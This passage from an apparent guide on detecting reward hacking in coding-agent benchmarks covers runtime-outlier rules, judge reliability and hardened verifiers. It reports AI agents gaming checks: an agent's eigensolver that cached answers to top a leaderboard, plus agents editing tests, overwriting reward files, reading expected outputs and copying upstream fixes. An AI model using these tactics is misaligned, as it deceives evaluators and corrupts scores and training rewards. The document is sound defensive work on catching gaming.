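2. Express each program's distance from the median as a ratio, dividing the larger time by the smaller. This gives 10, 1.8, 1.4, 1.25, 1.05, 1.05, 1.25, 1.5, 1.9 and 4.5.
3. Take the median of those ratios, which is about 1.46. This is the typical distance.
4. Flag any program that is faster than the median by more than four typical distances, or a factor of 1.46⁴, which is about 4.6.

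The rule flags a runtime t if ln t < m − 4d, where m is the median of the logarithms and d is their median distance from m. The threshold is a little over 4 ms, so the rule flags only the 2 ms program.

The cutoff of four is a choice, and a lower one would flag more programs. A reviewer can also rank solutions from many tasks by how many typical distances each lies below the median for its task, then check as many as time allows, starting with the furthest below. If most of the solutions may be gamed, the median should come from an earlier, trusted set.

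A program can still fall below the floor when its runtime looks ordinary beside the others. If the floor were 12 ms in this example, the 11 ms program would need checking too.

### Checking some of the unflagged solutions

Reviewers who check only flagged solutions can't tell how much gaming the rule missed. To estimate that, they also need to check a random sample of the unflagged solutions.

Suppose a rule flags 50 of 1,000 passing solutions, and reviewers confirm gaming in 30 of the 50. They also check a random 100 of the other 950 and find two gamed. That suggests the rule missed about 19 cases (2% of 950), so it caught 30 of roughly 49, or about 61%.

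The estimate is rough. With two gamed solutions in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or from 2 to 67 missed solutions. Finding none in the sample wouldn't rule out gaming. If 3% of the unflagged solutions were gamed, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, so as many as 28 could remain.

The sample has to be random for this to work. *BAITBENCH* compared two LLM judges with human labels, mostly on difficult cases. Both judges matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases with clear verdicts. Testing mostly difficult cases helps find where the judges go wrong, but it doesn't give their overall error rate, which is probably lower.

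With enough computing power, a developer can review every solution. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. An automatic scan marked suspicious commands, but LLM judges read every run, including those where the scan found nothing.

### Tests that separate the explanations

A very fast program may have computed the answer efficiently, returned a stored one, tampered with the clock or fitted itself to the visible tests. Each of the following tests separates some of these possibilities:

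| Test | What it separates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs on every timed call | Computing an answer from returning a stored one | Work hidden from the timer |
| A fresh process for each measurement | Speed of its own from speed that depends on earlier calls | Results stored in files |
| A clock that the program can't reach | A real time from a false one | Stored answers, which really are fast |
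| Held-out tests | A general solution from one fitted to visible tests | Correct answers obtained improperly |
| Comparing test files with the originals | An intact test suite from an altered one | Hardcoding |
| Profiling, which records the operations that ran and when | Work done while the clock was running from work skipped or moved elsewhere | Whether the task allowed the program to skip that work |
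| Reading the code | A permitted shortcut from a forbidden one | Subtle exploits that the reader overlooks |

Most of these checks can run automatically. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) combines several by scoring each submission twice. The agent can read the first scorer and, on some tasks, edit it. The second scorer runs in an isolated container and recalculates the score on data the agent can't access. A large gap between the two scores is a good reason to investigate.

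A solution can fail a test without having been gamed. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, for example, some programs were correct even though the agent had edited or deleted test files. If the test files differ from the originals, the reviewer should restore them and rerun the program before judging it.

Some benchmarks automatically reject suspicious programs without review. On KernelBench tasks, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* invalidates any kernel that contains certain code patterns or breaks a rule while running. Automatic rejection makes sense when an agent submits dozens of kernels per task, but it also rejects legitimate kernels that happen to contain a banned pattern.

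### An eigensolver that remembered its answers

In July 2026, a program with a time of 1.203 ms led a GPU MODE contest on eigendecomposition for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The second-place time was 7.100 ms. For each symmetric matrix A, a program had to find a matrix Q of eigenvectors and a list L of eigenvalues such that A = Q diag(L) Qᵀ. Each program's score was the geometric mean of its times on 13 workloads.

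*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* explains where the time came from. Twinkle, the AI agent that developed the program for its user, Matt, wrote it, so this is the entrant's own account. It admits that the result was worthless, which makes it easier to believe than a boast.

The result stood out because it was nearly six times as fast as second place and 25 times as fast as the same author's best honest solver, which took 29.932 ms. But a floor based on memory traffic wouldn't have been enough to flag it. The largest workload contained 640 matrices of 512 by 512 numbers. Reading them and writing the eigenvectors moves about 1.3 billion bytes, which takes the B200 only about 0.17 ms, well below the result's time. An arithmetic floor is hard to set because different methods need different amounts of work.

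The benchmark first ran the program on a copy of each input to check its answers, then timed it on the same numbers in the same process. The program made a fingerprint of each input from its shape and 256 of its numbers. If the fingerprint was new, it ran a real eigensolver and stored the result. Otherwise it returned the stored result. The checking run had already stored the results, so every timed call was a lookup, and most of the 1.203 ms went on making the fingerprint. The benchmark cleared the GPU's cache before each timed run, but that didn't delete results the program had saved in its own memory.

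This program would have passed several of the tests in the table. An outside clock would have measured the same time as the leaderboard. On held-out matrices, the program would have run its real solver and returned correct answers. It also hadn't changed the test files.

Using new inputs for every timed call would have exposed this program, because it would have had to solve each one while the clock was running. Keeping the inputs secret isn't enough if the benchmark times the same matrix repeatedly, since the program can store the answer on the first call. A fresh process helps only if the benchmark times the first call in it. Twinkle also suggests looking for programs whose first call is much slower than later ones, or that hold on to a lot of GPU memory. This program's limit for stored results was about 900 megabytes.

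Profiling would have shown that no eigendecomposition ran during the timed calls, but not whether that was against the rules. Twinkle's answer to whether the program had cheated is "It depends on the contract." A service that keeps receiving the same matrix should store the answer, and 1.203 ms would be a fair measure of how quickly it responds to a repeated request. The contest was meant to compare how quickly programs solve new matrices, so the same lookup was gaming in that setting. A benchmark can publish separate times for new and repeated inputs if both matter.

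Even the service couldn't safely use this program as written. The fingerprint covered only 256 of the 168 million numbers in the largest workload. If only the other numbers changed, the program would return the answer for the old matrices. A reviewer could show this by changing a number outside those 256.

A ban on storing anything between calls would be too broad. The legitimate solver also kept its working memory and its connection to NVIDIA's library, which reduced setup time, but it stored no answers.

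That solver was also unusually fast on one set of inputs, taking 8.39 ms for 640 matrices whose eigenvalues were nearly all close to 1 or −1, compared with 107 ms for 640 ordinary matrices of the same size. If every eigenvalue is exactly 1 or −1, the matrices (I + A)/2 and (I − A)/2 separate the two groups of eigenvectors, so most of the usual work is unnecessary. The solver checked that a matrix was of this kind before using the shortcut. Its only debatable feature was that it could return the centre of each cluster instead of the individual eigenvalues, which relies on the checker's tolerance. The shortcut is legitimate if the contest required only that level of accuracy.

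The cached entry no longer appears in the ranking. On 13 July, Matt's remaining entry was 27th, at 39.976 ms, and the leader's time was 6.598 ms.

### How reliable are the readers?

When the tests don't settle whether a solution games the verifier, a person or an LLM judge has to read the code and the transcript. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) examines how well judges do this. Its dataset, TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), is unrelated to the TRACE score. It contains 517 artificial conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them free of gaming.

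GPT-5.2, the best of six judges, scored 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for gamed conversations and one for honest ones, not the share of gamed conversations it caught. Flipping a coin would score about 50% on this mix of conversations. A judge that never flagged an honest conversation but caught only one gamed conversation in eight would score about 45%.

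Every conversation that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged was gamed, but it missed a large share of the gaming. It also gained the most from comparing conversations, improving by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten. The judges were the leading models of January 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The judges were worse at identifying the type of gaming when fewer of the conversations in a group were honest, and a comparison based on the median has the same weakness.

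Judges also tended to excuse gaming when the user in the conversation accepted the result, or when the agent was open about it. A user who understands a shortcut and agrees to it has changed the task, but some of these users hadn't noticed the shortcut. The judge's instructions should distinguish informed agreement from a failure to notice.

Three software engineers also reviewed the conversations. Their agreement on whether a conversation contained gaming was 0.776 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their difficulty ratings averaged 2.5 out of 5, which means a verdict took between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour. Deshpande and colleagues describe human performance as strong, but this was not an independent test of how often people get the verdict wrong, because the engineers' own labels served as the right answers and the dataset leaves out conversations they rejected.

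People can also apply different standards to the same evidence. Two researchers on Luo and colleagues' team independently sorted 39 runs into three categories and agreed on 31. In all eight disagreements, the same person was harsher. A written standard with worked examples should reduce such differences.

The reliability of a check also depends on what the reviewer can see. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome for each of 40 runs. It judged only 36% of them correctly, which is worse than chance, missing 65% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the others. The monitor that Bercovich and colleagues tested did far better with full transcripts, perhaps because those agents were told to look for exploits and so made their intentions plainer.

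A transcript shows what an agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected the reward. Zheng and colleagues also used the verifier's source code, a record of how the outcome was produced, and the environment's setup to settle their own labels.

Kim and colleagues examined a run in which an agent had to fix a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The agent first read an old change in the project's history, which is ordinary debugging. Later it downloaded the developers' fix for this very bug from GitHub and submitted the same change. Both actions involve looking at other people's code, so to tell them apart a reviewer has to know that the old change was already part of the project the agent received and that the fix wasn't.

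Kim and colleagues require their judge to quote the command or line of code behind every finding of gaming. *Aligning Autoresearch* numbers an agent's commands and asks the monitor to identify which ones involved gaming. A person can check these answers quickly, even in a long run.

Asking the same judge several times helps with random errors. In the TRACE conversations, repeated runs of one model agreed about 90% of the time, so a majority vote like the one Shetty and Jain used would remove some inconsistency, but not the mistakes that the judge makes every time. Luo and colleagues instead had a second judge argue against each verdict. If the two disagreed, another model decided. This changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

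Judges use different parts of a ten-point scale, so the same score from two judges can mean different things. Wong and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each judge in each environment.

### Building the checks into the verifier

Once a review has uncovered an exploit, the verifier can test for it in every later solution. *Multi-step SWE* tried to find exploits and add tests for them before any agent attempted the benchmark, by attacking its own verifiers.

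One attack on BoringSSL, a cryptography library, stored outputs and returned them for repeated inputs, much as the eigensolver did. This made an encryption function look 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs slightly on every timed call. In another attack, a background process overwrote the file containing the reward. A third submission, meant to be a set of tools for the Go programming language, read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 tests.

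The verifiers now rebuild each program from source in a separate container. They run it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward, and they stop any leftover processes before calculating the score. For speed tests, they build their own timing program and confirm that the function they time is the one the library calls. Otherwise, a program could give the timer a fast function and keep using a slow one.

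Other checks target very short or empty solutions. If fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero, so a program can't pass by exiting early. In a web page layout task, most elements have the same value for one property, so a program could earn partial credit by always printing that value. The verifier therefore credits an element only if all its layout values are correct.

After adding each check, the team reran both the attack and the reference solution. Rerunning the reference solution is as important as rerunning the attack, because a check that also rejects honest solutions would replace false passes with false failures.

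Even with these checks in place, the largest speedup among the correct results is 215x, in a library for 5G radio. That is higher than the 194x of the BoringSSL attack. One of the 5G library's reference solutions is 37.6 times as fast as the original code, so very large gains are possible there. A reviewer would still want to read the 215x program, but its speed is weaker evidence of gaming than it would be with a verifier that allowed stored answers.

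### Verdicts and what to do about them

A reviewer needs more than two possible verdicts, because a result can be wrong without anyone having gamed the verifier:

| Verdict | When it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed | There is evidence of how the solution got around the task | Withdraw the reward, look for the same exploit elsewhere and repair the verifier |
| Honest | The solution does the task within the rules | Keep the reward, and correct the threshold or floor if it was wrong |
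| Flawed task | The task or its tests accept something that nobody wanted, without clear exploitation | Repair or remove the task for every solution |
| Faulty measurement | The unusual result disappears under a sound measurement | Repair the timer and measure all solutions again, including the reference |
| Undecided | The evidence fits more than one explanation | Keep the solution out of training and report it separately |

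Luo and colleagues treat a pass as legitimate unless there is evidence against it. Before calling it a violation, they require a concrete way around the task, signs that the agent chose it knowingly, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one case, the answer was the output of a scrambling function, and the task gave away its first six characters. The agent made up an input that produced those characters. The made-up input had no other justification, so the case met all three conditions.

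In another case, the agent wrote the seven tests the user had asked for but put them in a new file instead of the required one, and the verifier accepted them. Luo and colleagues classify this as an unearned pass but not a violation, because the agent did the work and nothing suggests it was exploiting the verifier. The right response is to repair the verifier or clarify the task.

Some gaming has no effect on the reward. Kim and colleagues count weakening a test as gaming even when the grader later replaces the test file and the edit can't affect the score. Such an edit belongs in a report on the model's behaviour, but there is no undeserved reward to withdraw.

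A repair to a task needs its own review. Luo and colleagues describe a programming task in which agents could find information about the solution in the project's version history. An early repair blocked this route, and repeating the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers therefore have agents attempt each repaired task again, and they review any new passes by the original standard. New attempts also show whether the task is still solvable. Three models had passed a robot-modelling task by downloading the answer. After the researchers cut off internet access, only one new attempt passed, and it did so legitimately.

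The results should include a count of undecided cases. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed gaming in 30 of 50 flagged solutions. If they could clear only 12 of the others, 8 would remain undecided, and the gamed share would lie between 60% and 76%. Leaving those 8 out would give a single figure of 71%, which assumes that the undecided cases are gamed as often as the rest.
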